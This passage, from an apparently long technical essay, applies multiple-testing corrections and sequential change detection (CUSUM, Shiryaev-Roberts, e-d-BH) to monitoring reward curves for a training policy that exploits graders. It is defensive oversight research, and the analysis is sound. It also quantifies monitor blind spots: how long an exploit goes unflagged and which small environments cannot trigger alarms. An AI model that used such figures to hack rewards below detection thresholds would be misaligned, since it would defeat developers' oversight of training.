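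The exploit lifts the true pass rate only to 0.70, a z of about 3.0, so the test will usually miss it. Luck could still carry the observed rate above 0.77, and the chance of that is about 22% if the correlation within groups stays at 0.3. With more data the expected z grows as the square root of the number of steps. It reaches 3.66 after

$$50\times\left(\frac{3.66}{2.95}\right)^2 \approx 77$$

steps, at which point the observed rate is as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. Even odds of detection thus take about half as long again as the original window.

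Adding more tests requires relatively little extra data. Dividing 0.05 by all 24,000 tests instead of 400 raises the z threshold from 3.66 to 4.60, and an even chance of detecting the exploit then takes about 121 steps. Sixty times as many tests therefore require only 58% more data. The tail probability of a bell curve falls so steeply that a small increase in z offsets a large increase in the number of tests.

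Switching to Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg would not help detect an exploit in a single environment, because both compare the smallest p-value with the same 0.000125 threshold as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg detects more when several environments change together. If the policy exploited 20 of the 400 environments, Bonferroni would flag four or five of them on average after 50 steps. A large-sample calculation for Benjamini-Hochberg gives about nine, with an average of half a false alarm.

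### Which error a training team should control

Family-wise control suits alarms that trigger a disruptive action, such as pausing the run or automatically removing an environment from the mix, because even one false alarm then does serious harm. FDR control suits alarms that add environments to a queue for someone to check, where a few wasted checks do little harm. The 2021 paper *Hypotheses on a tree* makes the same distinction for scientific work, describing family-wise control as often too stringent for studies that aim at discovery, where it results in low power.

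The FDR is the share of flags that are false, averaged over all the windows that might have occurred, with a window without flags counted as zero. An FDR of 5% therefore does not mean that 95% of the flags will be real. In a window where nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the share is one if there are any flags and zero if there are none, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Under either kind of control at 5%, a team may see false alarms in up to 5 of every 100 such windows.

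Exploits may be much rarer than that. Suppose one window in 100 contains a single exploit, which the test catches 22% of the time. Then, on average, 100 windows include up to five with false alarms and 0.22 with a true one. More than nine alarms in ten could be false, even though the method limits the chance of any false alarm in a window to 5%, as intended.

A team that knows how many flags it can investigate could set the threshold from that number directly. The quantity is called the per-family error rate, the expected number of false alarms in one round of tests, and it is simply the number of tests multiplied by the p-value threshold. For the 400 reward curves and a 50-step window, the trade-off looks like this:

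| One-sided p-value threshold | z | Expected false alarms per window if nothing changes | Chance of flagging the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 20 | 92% |
| 0.0025 | 2.81 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.00135 (three standard errors) | 3.00 | 0.54 | 48% |
| 0.000125 (Bonferroni) | 3.66 | 0.05 | 22% |

Accepting one false alarm per window instead of one in every 20 windows more than doubles the chance of catching the exploit. This seems worthwhile if checking a flag means reading a few dozen rollouts, but probably not if it means stopping a large run.

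### When the tests depend on each other

Tests on a training run are not independent. One bad update to the shared weights can lower many pass rates at once, and the three metrics for an environment come from the same rollouts.

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other, but both are stricter than they need to be when the tests have strong positive dependence. If all 400 curves moved in perfect unison, they would amount to a single test, and the Bonferroni threshold would hold the family-wise error rate at 0.0125% instead of 5%. Hemerik suggests resampling methods for such cases because they can estimate the dependence from the data.

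The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a kind of positive dependence known as PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains PRDS in plain terms as the requirement that learning that one unaffected test has a small p-value must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Shared weights would plausibly create this kind of dependence, but the choice of baseline could undo it. If a developer compares each environment with the average of the whole run, a rise in one environment raises the average and makes all the others look lower. This effect is tiny with 400 environments but would not be with five.

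Without positive dependence, the FDR can be substantially worse than its nominal level, as *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) points out. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method removes the condition. It runs Benjamini-Hochberg with $\alpha$ divided by

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m,$$

which is roughly the natural logarithm of $m$ plus 0.58. This controls the FDR under any dependence at all, but *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the typical price as substantial conservatism and a loss of power. In the table of eight p-values the divisor is 2.72, and only the smallest p-value keeps its flag.

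For 400 environments, the Benjamini-Yekutieli divisor is 6.57, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.000019, a z of 4.12. This is stricter than Bonferroni, which gives a stronger guarantee and also assumes nothing about how the tests depend on each other. Benjamini-Yekutieli is looser than Bonferroni only from the seventh-smallest p-value onward. A team that expects one or two exploits at a time and isn't sure how its curves depend on each other would do better with Holm.

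Positive dependence also makes false alarms arrive in bunches, which the FDR does not show because it is an average. An FDR of 5% can mean that 95 windows have no flags and five have dozens each, all from one random shift in the shared weights. When many unrelated environments are flagged together, a common cause is a more natural first guess than dozens of separate exploits.

### Environments too small to raise an alarm

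Counts of passes and fails are discrete, so their p-values are too. Suppose an environment has a normal pass rate of 0.40 and supplies eight independent rollouts in a window. The most extreme outcome is that all eight pass, which has a p-value of $0.40^8 = 0.00066$. This is still five times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000125, so the environment cannot trigger an alarm whatever the policy does there. An alarm requires at least ten independent rollouts, since $0.40^{10} = 0.000105$.

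Real rollouts come in groups, which makes the problem worse. If the prompts' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution with a within-group correlation of 0.3, all 16 rollouts in a group pass about 2.1% of the time in a healthy environment. The p-value for two such groups is 0.00046, so even 32 passes out of 32 would not trigger an alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore uninformative for the five or six environments with two prompts or fewer in a 50-step window.

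With small samples, it is common for a corrected test to be unable to reject its hypothesis under any outcome. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives an example of 50 simulated tests with sample sizes averaging 15. The Bonferroni correction rejected four hypotheses and retained 46, but six of the 46 had too little data to be rejected under any outcome. A dashboard could mark such environments as "not testable" instead of leaving them green.

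A test that can never raise an alarm cannot raise a false one, so a correction for many tests does not need to count it. The statistician Robert Tarone based a correction on this fact in 1990, and *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) describes and improves it. Tarone's method finds the smallest number $k$ for which no more than $k$ tests could reach a p-value of $\alpha/k$, and uses $\alpha/k$ as the threshold for every test. Suppose that half of the 400 environments had eight independent rollouts each and the other half had 23. The environments with eight rollouts drop out of the count, and the threshold rises from $0.05/400$ to $0.05/200$. An environment with 23 rollouts now needs 18 passes for an alarm instead of 19.

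For each candidate threshold, Zhu and Guo add up every environment's actual probability of a false alarm, which may be far below the threshold. With ten independent rollouts, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.000105 and the next is 0.0017. At a threshold of 0.001, the environment would therefore add only 0.000105 to the total, whereas Bonferroni counts the full 0.001. They prove that their method flags everything that Tarone's does, and that it controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, provided that we know the distribution each p-value has when nothing has changed. In a training run that distribution depends on an estimated correlation, so the guarantee would be approximate.

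None of these refinements adds data. If 100 environments in the invented run were too small to test, dropping them would lower the required z for the others from 3.66 to 3.59, but those 100 would go unmonitored until they had collected more prompts.

### Testing families before their members

A developer can also use families of environments, such as those that share grader code, to decide which environments to test. Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, arranged hypotheses in a tree and tested them from the top down. In a training run, the developer would first test each family, then individual environments only in the flagged families. According to *Hypotheses on a tree* (2021), Yekutieli's method relies on very strong independence assumptions. These would be hard to meet in a training run, because a family's curve uses the same rollouts as its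 members' curves.

Testing in two stages also creates a bias if the second stage ignores the first. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, calculate its size for an example with 100 families of two hypotheses each, in which nothing has changed. They select every family that has a p-value below 0.05, then apply Bonferroni at 5% within each selected family. On average, about half of the selected families contain a false alarm, because only families where chance had already produced a small p-value were selected.

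They correct for this selection by making the second stage stricter. If $R$ of $m$ families pass the first stage, the developer tests the members of each passing family at level $Rq/m$ instead of $q$. When the families are independent, this keeps the expected error, averaged over the selected families, at or below $q$. They prove similar results for positively dependent tests when the second stage uses Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg.

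Suppose the invented run's 400 environments form 20 families of 20. If the policy exploits a single environment and only its family passes, the level inside that family is $0.05 \times 1/20 = 0.0025$. Bonferroni divides this among the 20 members, which gives 0.000125, the same threshold as the plain correction. The two-stage method is therefore no more sensitive to a single exploit, and it could be less sensitive, since one exploited member barely moves the family's average. Selecting families by their smallest member p-value avoids that loss.

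Pooling by family detects the problem much sooner if all 20 members share a faulty grader and the policy exploits it in every one. With 20 families, the Bonferroni threshold for a family is a z of 2.81. The family's pooled curve should reach that within about three steps, while a single environment would take 77 steps to reach its own threshold. After ten steps, the family's z is about 5.9, while a typical member's is only 1.3. Benjamini and Bogomolov note that a weak signal may show that a family contains an effect without showing where. That is enough here, because the developer can start by reading the shared grader.

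The guarantee applies to the average over families, not to the pooled list of flags. In one of their examples, 36 selected families contain one correct flag each, and four contain ten flags each, half of them false. The average share of false alarms per family is 5%, but a team that works through all 76 flags in a single queue will find that 20 of them, or 26%, are false.

### Higher criticism: many weak signals without a known family

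An exploit could also spread weakly across environments that share no grader code, for instance if the policy learns a style of answer that several unrelated model graders overrate. The exploit might then not push any single curve across a corrected threshold. A global test checks only whether the p-values as a whole look like chance.

Tukey's version follows from his story about the psychologist. It compares the fraction of tests that are significant at 5% with the 5% expected by chance, and divides the difference by its standard error:

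$$\text{HC}_{0.05} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\text{fraction significant} - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}}.$$

He called this higher criticism and suggested that a value of 2 or more indicates that the tests are significant as a whole. The psychologist's 11 significant results out of 250 tests would give a value of −0.4.

Suppose the policy exploits 20 of the 400 environments, scattered across the mix, and 23 steps later each of the 20 has an expected z of 2. About 13 of them will have p-values below 0.05, as will about 19 of the other 380 by chance. The total is 32, compared with the 20 expected by chance alone, which gives a score of about 2.7. The test has roughly a three-in-four chance of reaching a score of 2, while Bonferroni has only a slightly better than even chance of flagging any environment.

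Donoho and Jin extended the idea by taking the largest score over all significance levels up to some limit $\alpha_0$. With the p-values sorted, the statistic is

$$\text{HC}^* = \max_{i\le \alpha_0 n} \frac{\sqrt n\,\bigl(i/n - p_{(i)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

They proved that, as the number of tests $n$ grows, this method detects a small fraction of weak signals wherever the best possible test could, without needing the number or strength of the signals as input. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg can miss signals that this method detects when the number of affected tests is between about $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/2}$, or between about 4 and 20 for 400 environments. With fewer than 4 affected environments, looking at the most extreme curve works just as well in theory, and with more than 20, the run-wide average begins to show the change.

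These results describe very large numbers of tests, far more than 400. Donoho and Jin calculate that, for one combination of signals that is detectable in theory, the expected score would be below its approximate critical value even with ten billion tests. The smallest p-value can also dominate the statistic, so they recommend ignoring p-values below $1/n$ in samples of moderate size. In the invented run, a smallest p-value of 0.000125 would give a score of 4.2 by itself, and one that small occurs by chance in 5% of healthy windows. A developer can find a suitable alarm threshold by simulating many healthy windows, preferably with the dependence between environments estimated from the run's own logs. Otherwise, a common shift in the weights would look like many weak exploits.

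An alarm from higher criticism doesn't identify the affected environments. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, note that identifying the changed streams can take more evidence than detecting a change somewhere. In the example with 20 exploited environments, 19 of the 32 p-values below 0.05 would come from healthy environments, so a developer who inspected all 32 would waste more than half of the effort. The inspection might still be worthwhile, because it would find most of the affected environments by checking only 32 of the 400.

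## Controlling false alarms when every curve is watched continuously

The corrections above assume that a developer tests each 50-step window once, after it ends. On a live dashboard, the curves update after every training step, and the developer reacts when one looks wrong. Checking often and acting as soon as an alarm appears both raise the error rate far above its nominal level, and they need different remedies.

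### Why a test that is valid once fails under repeated checks

If a developer runs a one-sided test at the 5% level on each of the 20 separate 50-step windows in a 1,000-step run, a single healthy environment has a $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. Checking a moving 50-step window after every step makes the chance even higher, because it includes those 20 checks and more than 900 others.

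Using all the data since the start of the run doesn't solve the problem. The z of a cumulative average fluctuates as data arrive, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so anyone who watched long enough would flag every healthy environment. A cumulative average also reacts slowly to an exploit that starts late, because hundreds of healthy steps dilute the exploit's effect.

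### The CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts recursions

Sequential change detection replaces the average with a running measure of the evidence for a change. Each observation contributes a likelihood ratio, which is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. In the invented run, where the exploit raises the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.70, a pass contributes $0.70/0.40 = 1.75$ and a failure contributes $0.30/0.60 = 0.5$.

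The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories, adds up the logarithms of these ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln L_n\}, \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

where $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio of observation $n$. It raises an alarm when $W_n$ crosses a threshold $b$. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure works with the ratios themselves:

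$$R_n = (1+R_{n-1})\,L_n, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The table below shows both methods applied to ten invented rollouts, each from a different prompt so that the results are independent. A pass adds 0.56 to the CUSUM and a failure subtracts 0.69.

| Rollout | Result | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.56 | 2.63 |
| 3 | Fail | 0 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.56 | 4.92 |
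| 5 | Pass | 1.12 | 10.36 |
| 6 | Pass | 1.68 | 19.89 |
| 7 | Fail | 0.99 | 10.44 |
| 8 | Pass | 1.55 | 20.03 |
| 9 | Pass | 2.10 | 36.79 |
| 10 | Pass | 2.66 | 66.14 |

CUSUM returns to zero at the third rollout, so the final value of 2.66 depends only on the six passes and one failure that follow. These are $1.75^6\times0.5 = 14.4$ times as likely under a pass rate of 0.70 as under 0.40, and $\ln 14.4 = 2.66$. In effect, CUSUM computes this likelihood ratio for every possible starting point of the change and uses the largest. Shiryaev-Roberts adds the ratios for all ten starting points, which gives 66.1. Neither procedure requires knowing when the change began, and a long healthy period beforehand doesn't weaken the evidence for a late change.

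Both procedures require the developer to assume what the pass rate will be after the change. With independent rollouts, a CUSUM tuned to a rate of 0.70 drifts upward only if the true rate exceeds about 0.55, so it would be poor at detecting an exploit that raises the rate to 0.50. A developer can average several Shiryaev-Roberts statistics tuned to different rates, but the average detects a change to any one of those rates slightly more slowly than a statistic tuned to that rate alone.

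### Average run length with 400 detectors

The usual measure of a detector's false alarms is its average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing changes. In its review of the field, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound of $e^b$ observations on the average run length of a CUSUM with threshold $b$. A threshold of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm.

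This bound requires correct likelihood ratios, so the detector has to account for the correlation within groups. If it treated rollouts as independent, a group of 16 passes would add $16\times0.56\approx9.0$ to the CUSUM statistic and trigger an alarm by itself. At a correlation of 0.3, about 2.1% of healthy groups are all passes, so a run with 64 groups per step would average more than one false alarm per step.

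The detector should instead treat each group as a single observation. If the prompts' pass probabilities follow beta distributions with correlation 0.3 before and after the change, a group of 16 passes has a likelihood ratio of 8.4, compared with 7,738 under independence. The ratio is 1.6 for twelve passes, 0.95 for nine and 0.10 for zero. The logarithm of 8.4 is 2.1, so one easy prompt can no longer set off an alarm.

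Suppose every detector has an average run length of exactly 1,000 updates. Each environment appears in about 15% of steps, so the 400 detectors together receive about 59 updates per step. Once the detectors have been running for a while, one of them raises a false alarm about every 17 steps, or nearly 60 times in a run of 1,000 steps. More generally, if $K$ independent detectors each take an average time $A$ to raise a false alarm, and their waiting times are roughly exponential, the first alarm comes after about $A/K$.

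To reduce the rate to one false alarm per 1,000 steps, each detector would need an average run length of about 59,000 updates. The CUSUM threshold would rise only from 6.9 to about 11.0, because it grows with the logarithm of the average run length.

In a simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 100 separate Shiryaev-Roberts detectors ran for 400 steps on data in which nothing changed. Each detector had a threshold of 8,000, which limited its own chance of a false alarm over those steps to 5% but was not adjusted for the number of detectors. At least one of the 100 raised an alarm in 97% of the runs.

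### The conflict between average run length and the FDR

A team might prefer to control the FDR, as Benjamini-Hochberg does for a single round of tests. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no procedure with a finite average run length can do so for a user who chooses when to stop. Even if nothing ever changes, such a procedure is certain to raise an alarm eventually. If the user stops at that alarm, every flag is false, so the worst-case FDR and the worst-case family-wise error rate are both one. Raising the threshold delays the false alarm but does not prevent it.

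Despite this result, FDR control is still possible at a step chosen in advance. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, achieve it by converting each CUSUM value into a p-value and applying Benjamini-Hochberg at every step. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this method at a 5% level on 100 streams (sequences of observations, like an environment's successive groups) in which nothing changed. The estimated FDR was close to 5% at fixed steps (0.051 at step 100, 0.054 at step 200 and 0.047 at step 400), but it was 0.906 when they evaluated each run at its first alarm.

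Both results are correct because different runs have false flags at different steps. About 5% of runs have one at any given step, but over 400 steps most runs have at least one. The 5% guarantee applies when a developer opens the dashboard at a step scheduled in advance, such as step 400, but not when they open it because an alarm has just gone off, which is how most teams would use an alarm.

One option is to let the average run length become infinite, so that the procedure has a good chance of never raising an alarm in a healthy run. Halme and Koivunen describe earlier methods that do this with CUSUM thresholds that rise over time. These methods are slow to detect late changes because the threshold is high by then.

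### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose allowing more error when the user monitors for longer. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), is

$$\text{EOP} = \sup\;\frac{\text{error at }\tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]},$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the user stops and acts, and the error can be the FDR, the family-wise error rate or the expected number of false alarms. The supremum, or worst case, covers every possible set of change times and every stopping rule that has a finite expected duration and uses only data already seen. The user might stop at the first flag, at the fifth, or when the compute budget runs out.

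If the EOP is at most $\alpha$, the error is at most $\alpha B$ for any rule with an expected duration of $B$ steps or less. Suppose the developer of the invented run accepts an FDR of 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The level is then

$$\alpha = \frac{0.1}{1000} = 0.0001.$$

The developer can act on an alarm at any step of the run, and the FDR will still be at most 0.1. Controlling the FDR version of EOP also guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, which is 10,000 steps here.

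Unlike an average run length alone, EOP control provides guarantees even after some environments have changed. Suppose the developer pauses the run once five environments are flagged at the same time, but the policy has exploited only two. At least three of the five flags must be false, a share of 3/5, so the expected wait before such a pause is at least $3/(5\alpha) = 6{,}000$ steps.

This guarantee is weaker than ordinary FDR control. The permitted error grows with the expected duration, and at this $\alpha$ the bound reaches one for a run of 10,000 steps, so it no longer limits the error. A longer run needs a smaller $\alpha$ from the beginning.

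### E-values, e-detectors and e-d-BH

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. One example is the likelihood ratio of a single rollout. In a healthy environment, it equals 1.75 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so its expected value is $0.4\times1.75+0.6\times0.5 = 1$. A large e-value is evidence of a change because it would be unlikely otherwise. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 when nothing has changed.

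An e-detector relaxes this condition for continuous monitoring. It is a non-negative process $M_t$ whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time, when nothing has changed. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic satisfies this because each update adds 1 and then multiplies by a ratio with a mean of 1, so its expected value grows by 1 per update. CUSUM, written without the logarithm, keeps only the largest of the products that Shiryaev-Roberts adds up, so it never exceeds their sum and is also an e-detector.

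Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine one e-detector per stream in a procedure called e-d-BH, which adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-detectors. At each step, it sorts the $K$ detector values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th value satisfies

$$M^{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

It then flags the $r$ strongest streams. In the invented run, $K = 400$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, so a single environment needs a detector value of

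$$\frac{400}{0.0001} = 4{,}000{,}000.$$

If ten environments change together, each detector's value has to reach only 400,000 to be flagged. Ten detectors with values between 400,000 and 900,000 would therefore all be flagged, although none of them could be flagged alone.

The proof that this controls EOP is short. Suppose that e-d-BH raises $N$ flags, of which $V$ are false. Every flagged detector has a value $M$ of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, which rearranges to $1/N \le \alpha M/K$. Adding this up over the $V$ false flags gives

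$$\frac{V}{N} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{unaffected}} M.$$

There are at most $K$ unaffected detectors, and each has an expected value of at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, so the FDR is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. This holds even if the streams are dependent, as long as each detector's expected value stays within bounds given the past data from all the streams, not just its own.

A simpler version, e-d-Bonferroni, uses the same threshold of $K/\alpha$ for every stream. It controls the expected number of false alarms, a stricter criterion, and treats a lone exploit exactly as e-d-BH does.

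The likelihood ratios require an accurate model of healthy behaviour, but not of the exploit. If rollouts are independent and the healthy pass rate is 0.40, the ratio has a mean of 1 whatever pass rate the developer assumes after the exploit begins. A wrong assumption slows detection but leaves the error guarantee intact. However, if honest learning raises the healthy rate above 0.40, the ratio's mean exceeds 1 and the guarantee fails.

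Nobody knows the full healthy distribution of KL to the reference policy or of entropy, but a cruder detector doesn't need it. One simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas uses only the sign of each observation, multiplying the evidence by 1.5 for a positive value and by 0.5 for a negative one. In a training run, a developer could do the same for values above and below the metric's normal median, and the factor would average 1 as long as that median was correct. A single extreme value, such as the 982 nats that one honest rollout can add to the k3 estimate, would multiply the evidence by at most 1.5.

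### Simulated error and delay

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their procedures with existing ones on 100 independent streams of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. In some settings, the means of 50 streams rose by 0.5 at step 101 or step 251. They monitored for 400 steps with an error budget of 0.05, so the threshold for e-d-BH was $800{,}000/r$. In each of 3,000 simulated runs per setting, they stopped each method at its first alarm and counted its true and false flags.

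Two of the competitors are Bayesian, meaning they start from assumed probabilities for when each stream will change. One is MD-FDR (Chen, Zhang and Poor, 2020). The other, from *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (Lu, Chen and Li, 2022), flags as many streams as it can while keeping the flagged streams' average probability of being unchanged below 5%.

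| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, change at 101 | Correct flags, change at 101 | FDR, change at 251 | Correct flags, change at 251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 0.027 | 0.003 | 2.05 | 0.021 | 1.98 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 0.027 | 0.003 | 1.07 | 0.020 | 1.06 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each step | 0.906 | 0.620 | 1.18 | 0.816 | 0.61 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% divided by 400 steps | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.75 | 0.005 | 1.82 |
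| MD-FDR | 0.029 | 0.009 | 2.01 | 0.025 | 1.84 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.949 | 0.695 | 0.40 | 0.919 | 0.10 |

Dividing the level by the number of steps fixes the method of Gandy and Lau, because the chances of error at 400 separate steps then add up to at most 5%. The fixed version is slower, with its first alarm coming 38 to 39 observations after the change, compared with about 29 for e-d-BH. The method of Lu and colleagues has a high error because it makes wrong assumptions about when streams change. When the change times followed the assumed probabilities, its FDR was 0.038 and it reported after 26 observations, half as many as e-d-BH needed.

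The first alarm identifies only about two of the 50 changed streams, so a second experiment ran each method until it was flagging 80% of the changed streams at once. This experiment included the method from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025), which controls the FDR at each fixed step.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps, no changes | Observations to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Observations to flag 80% of 50 changed streams |
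|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| Separate Shiryaev-Roberts detectors | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |

In this experiment, correcting for 100 streams with e-d-BH delays identification by 9 to 23 observations and cuts the chance of a false alarm from 97% to 3%. Each flag lowers the threshold for the next, so e-d-BH's advantage over e-d-Bonferroni is larger when more streams change and absent when a single exploit affects only one environment.

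A team that only needs to know that something has changed can get an alarm much sooner, as with higher criticism. In the paper's comparison, several methods were set to an average run length of 1,000, and 25 of 50 streams shifted by 0.4. A method that sums all the CUSUM values took 8.0 observations on average to raise an alarm, while e-d-BH took 26.8. With only five changed streams, the averages were 37.2 and 43.6, so most of the advantage disappears when few streams change.

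These simulations are easier than a training run. Every stream produced an observation at every step, whereas an environment in the invented run appears in only 15% of steps. The methods were also given the exact healthy distribution in the bell-curve experiments. Some simulations did test the sign-based detector on correlated streams and heavy-tailed noise, and the FDR of e-d-BH stayed well below 0.05.

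### Which errors the alternatives control

The available methods differ in what they count as an error and in what happens to a stream after a flag.

| Method | What it controls | Main assumptions | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandy and Lau | FDR at each fixed step | Independent streams; known healthy distribution | The chart continues, and the flag can disappear |
| Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* | Expected share of changed streams among those still active | Known distributions before and after a change; known probabilities for the change times | The stream leaves permanently |
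| Lee and colleagues | FDR at each fixed step | Known distributions before and after a change, given past data; streams may depend on each other | The team may keep, remove or replace the stream |
| Dandapanthula and Ramdas, e-d-BH | FDR relative to expected monitoring time, at any stopping time | Detectors that remain valid given data from all streams | Monitoring continues, and the flag can disappear |
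| Alpha-investing, LORD and SAFFRON | FDR, or a close variant, over a growing list of finished tests | Valid p-values, usually independent | The test is over |

Gandy and Lau designed their method for streams that nobody can restart, such as a hospital's results. They also cap the CUSUM value so that it can fall quickly once a problem ends. In their example, a stream had a problem from step 20 to step 60. The capped chart signalled from step 33 to step 66, while an uncapped one kept signalling until step 86. The cap would help a developer who has repaired a grader check whether the exploit has gone.

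Chen and Li consider the opposite error, a changed stream that remains in use. They start from a pool of exam questions, some of which leak to future candidates, and their method keeps the expected share of leaked questions in the pool below a limit. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other method that meets the limit keeps more questions in use at any time. This matches the aim of removing exploited environments from a training mix, but the limit must be low enough for the problem. One exploited environment in 400 is a share of 0.25%, so a limit of 1%, the example value in their paper, would not require its removal.

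Lee and colleagues' method uses the same Shiryaev-Roberts statistics as e-d-BH but divides them by the number of steps so far. For an FDR of 0.1 in the invented run, its threshold at step $t$ would be $4{,}000\,t/r$. At step 100, a lone environment would need 400,000, compared with 4,000,000 under e-d-BH, and the two thresholds become equal at step 1,000. A team that reviews flags only at a few steps fixed in advance would do better with this method, though the 10% limit applies to each review separately.

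The basic method also allows streams to enter and leave, provided that $K$ is an upper limit on the number active at once. This suits a run in which developers retire broken environments and add new ones. Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active streams over 30 steps, replacing each stream after it was flagged. With a permitted FDR of 0.1, the highest FDR at any step was 0.0125, and 21% of the streams without flags had changed. A more sensitive version, which assumes that streams are positively dependent and observations are independent over time, raised the FDR to 0.081 and lowered that share to 11%. The basic method was quite conservative in this simulation.

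*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) distinguishes many streams that are still producing data from a single sequence of finished experiments, each with its final p-value. Online FDR rules are for the second case. They determine whether to reject each hypothesis as its p-value arrives, when the number still to come is unknown.

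Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, treats the permitted error as a budget that shrinks with each test that finds nothing and grows with each discovery. LORD, by Javanmard and Montanari, sets the level of each test based on when past discoveries occurred. Its later version keeps the sum of all levels used so far below the false discovery rate (FDR) limit multiplied by the number of discoveries, counting zero discoveries as one. SAFFRON reduces the budget only for tests with large p-values, which helps when many of the tested environments have really changed.

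In the invented run, each completed 50-step window of a reward curve could supply one p-value, giving 8,000 in 1,000 steps. With no discoveries and a LORD budget of 0.1 spread evenly, each test gets a level of 0.0000125, which requires a z of about 4.2. The exploit has an expected z of 3.0 in a full window, so a test on one such window would detect it only about 9% of the time. Each test uses only its own window, whereas a CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts statistic would accumulate evidence across windows. Online rules fit better when each test is a separate investigation, such as an audit of a new grader.

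The e-d-BH guarantee covers only the flags that are active when the team acts, not an accumulated queue of everything ever flagged. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave permanent removal and repeated changes for future work. If developers retire each flagged environment and continue the run, errors from successive decisions can add up beyond the stated limit.

### Steps in which an environment does not appear

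When a step has no data from an environment, Lee and colleagues keep that environment's CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts statistics unchanged until it appears again, skipping the usual addition of 1 to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. If one step contains two prompts from the same environment, the detector can multiply their likelihood ratios and make a single update.

Leaving the statistic unchanged also permits a lower threshold. In a healthy environment, its expected value equals the expected number of steps in which the environment appeared. After 1,000 steps, that is about 148 instead of 1,000. Using this smaller value in the e-d-BH proof multiplies the FDR bound by 0.148. The developer can then raise $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to about 0.00068 and still have an FDR of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps. This lowers the threshold for a lone environment from 4,000,000 to about 592,000.

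This works only if the choice of environments doesn't depend on results the detector hasn't processed yet. Drawing environments at random meets this condition, and so does choosing them based on earlier results. Discarding a group because all its rewards are identical violates it, because the decision depends on the outcomes the detector is about to use. The detectors, like the curves, should therefore include the discarded groups.

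## How quickly an exploit in one environment can be detected

Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but gives a real exploit more time to spread. Change-detection theory sets a lower limit on the detection delay, the time from the start of a change to the alarm. The limit depends on how many false alarms the team accepts and how much information each rollout carries.

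### The Lorden-Lai bound

Nobody knows in advance when an exploit will begin, so theorists judge a detector by its average delay for the worst possible starting time. Lorden proved a lower bound on a strict version of this delay in 1971, and Lai later proved one for a milder version. As Halme and Koivunen present it, any detector with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ observations has

$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}\,(1+o(1)), \qquad I = \sum_x f_1(x)\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

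where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of an observation before and after the change. When each observation is a rollout, $I$ is the information per rollout. The term $o(1)$ vanishes as $\gamma$ grows, so $\ln\gamma/I$ is a first-order approximation.

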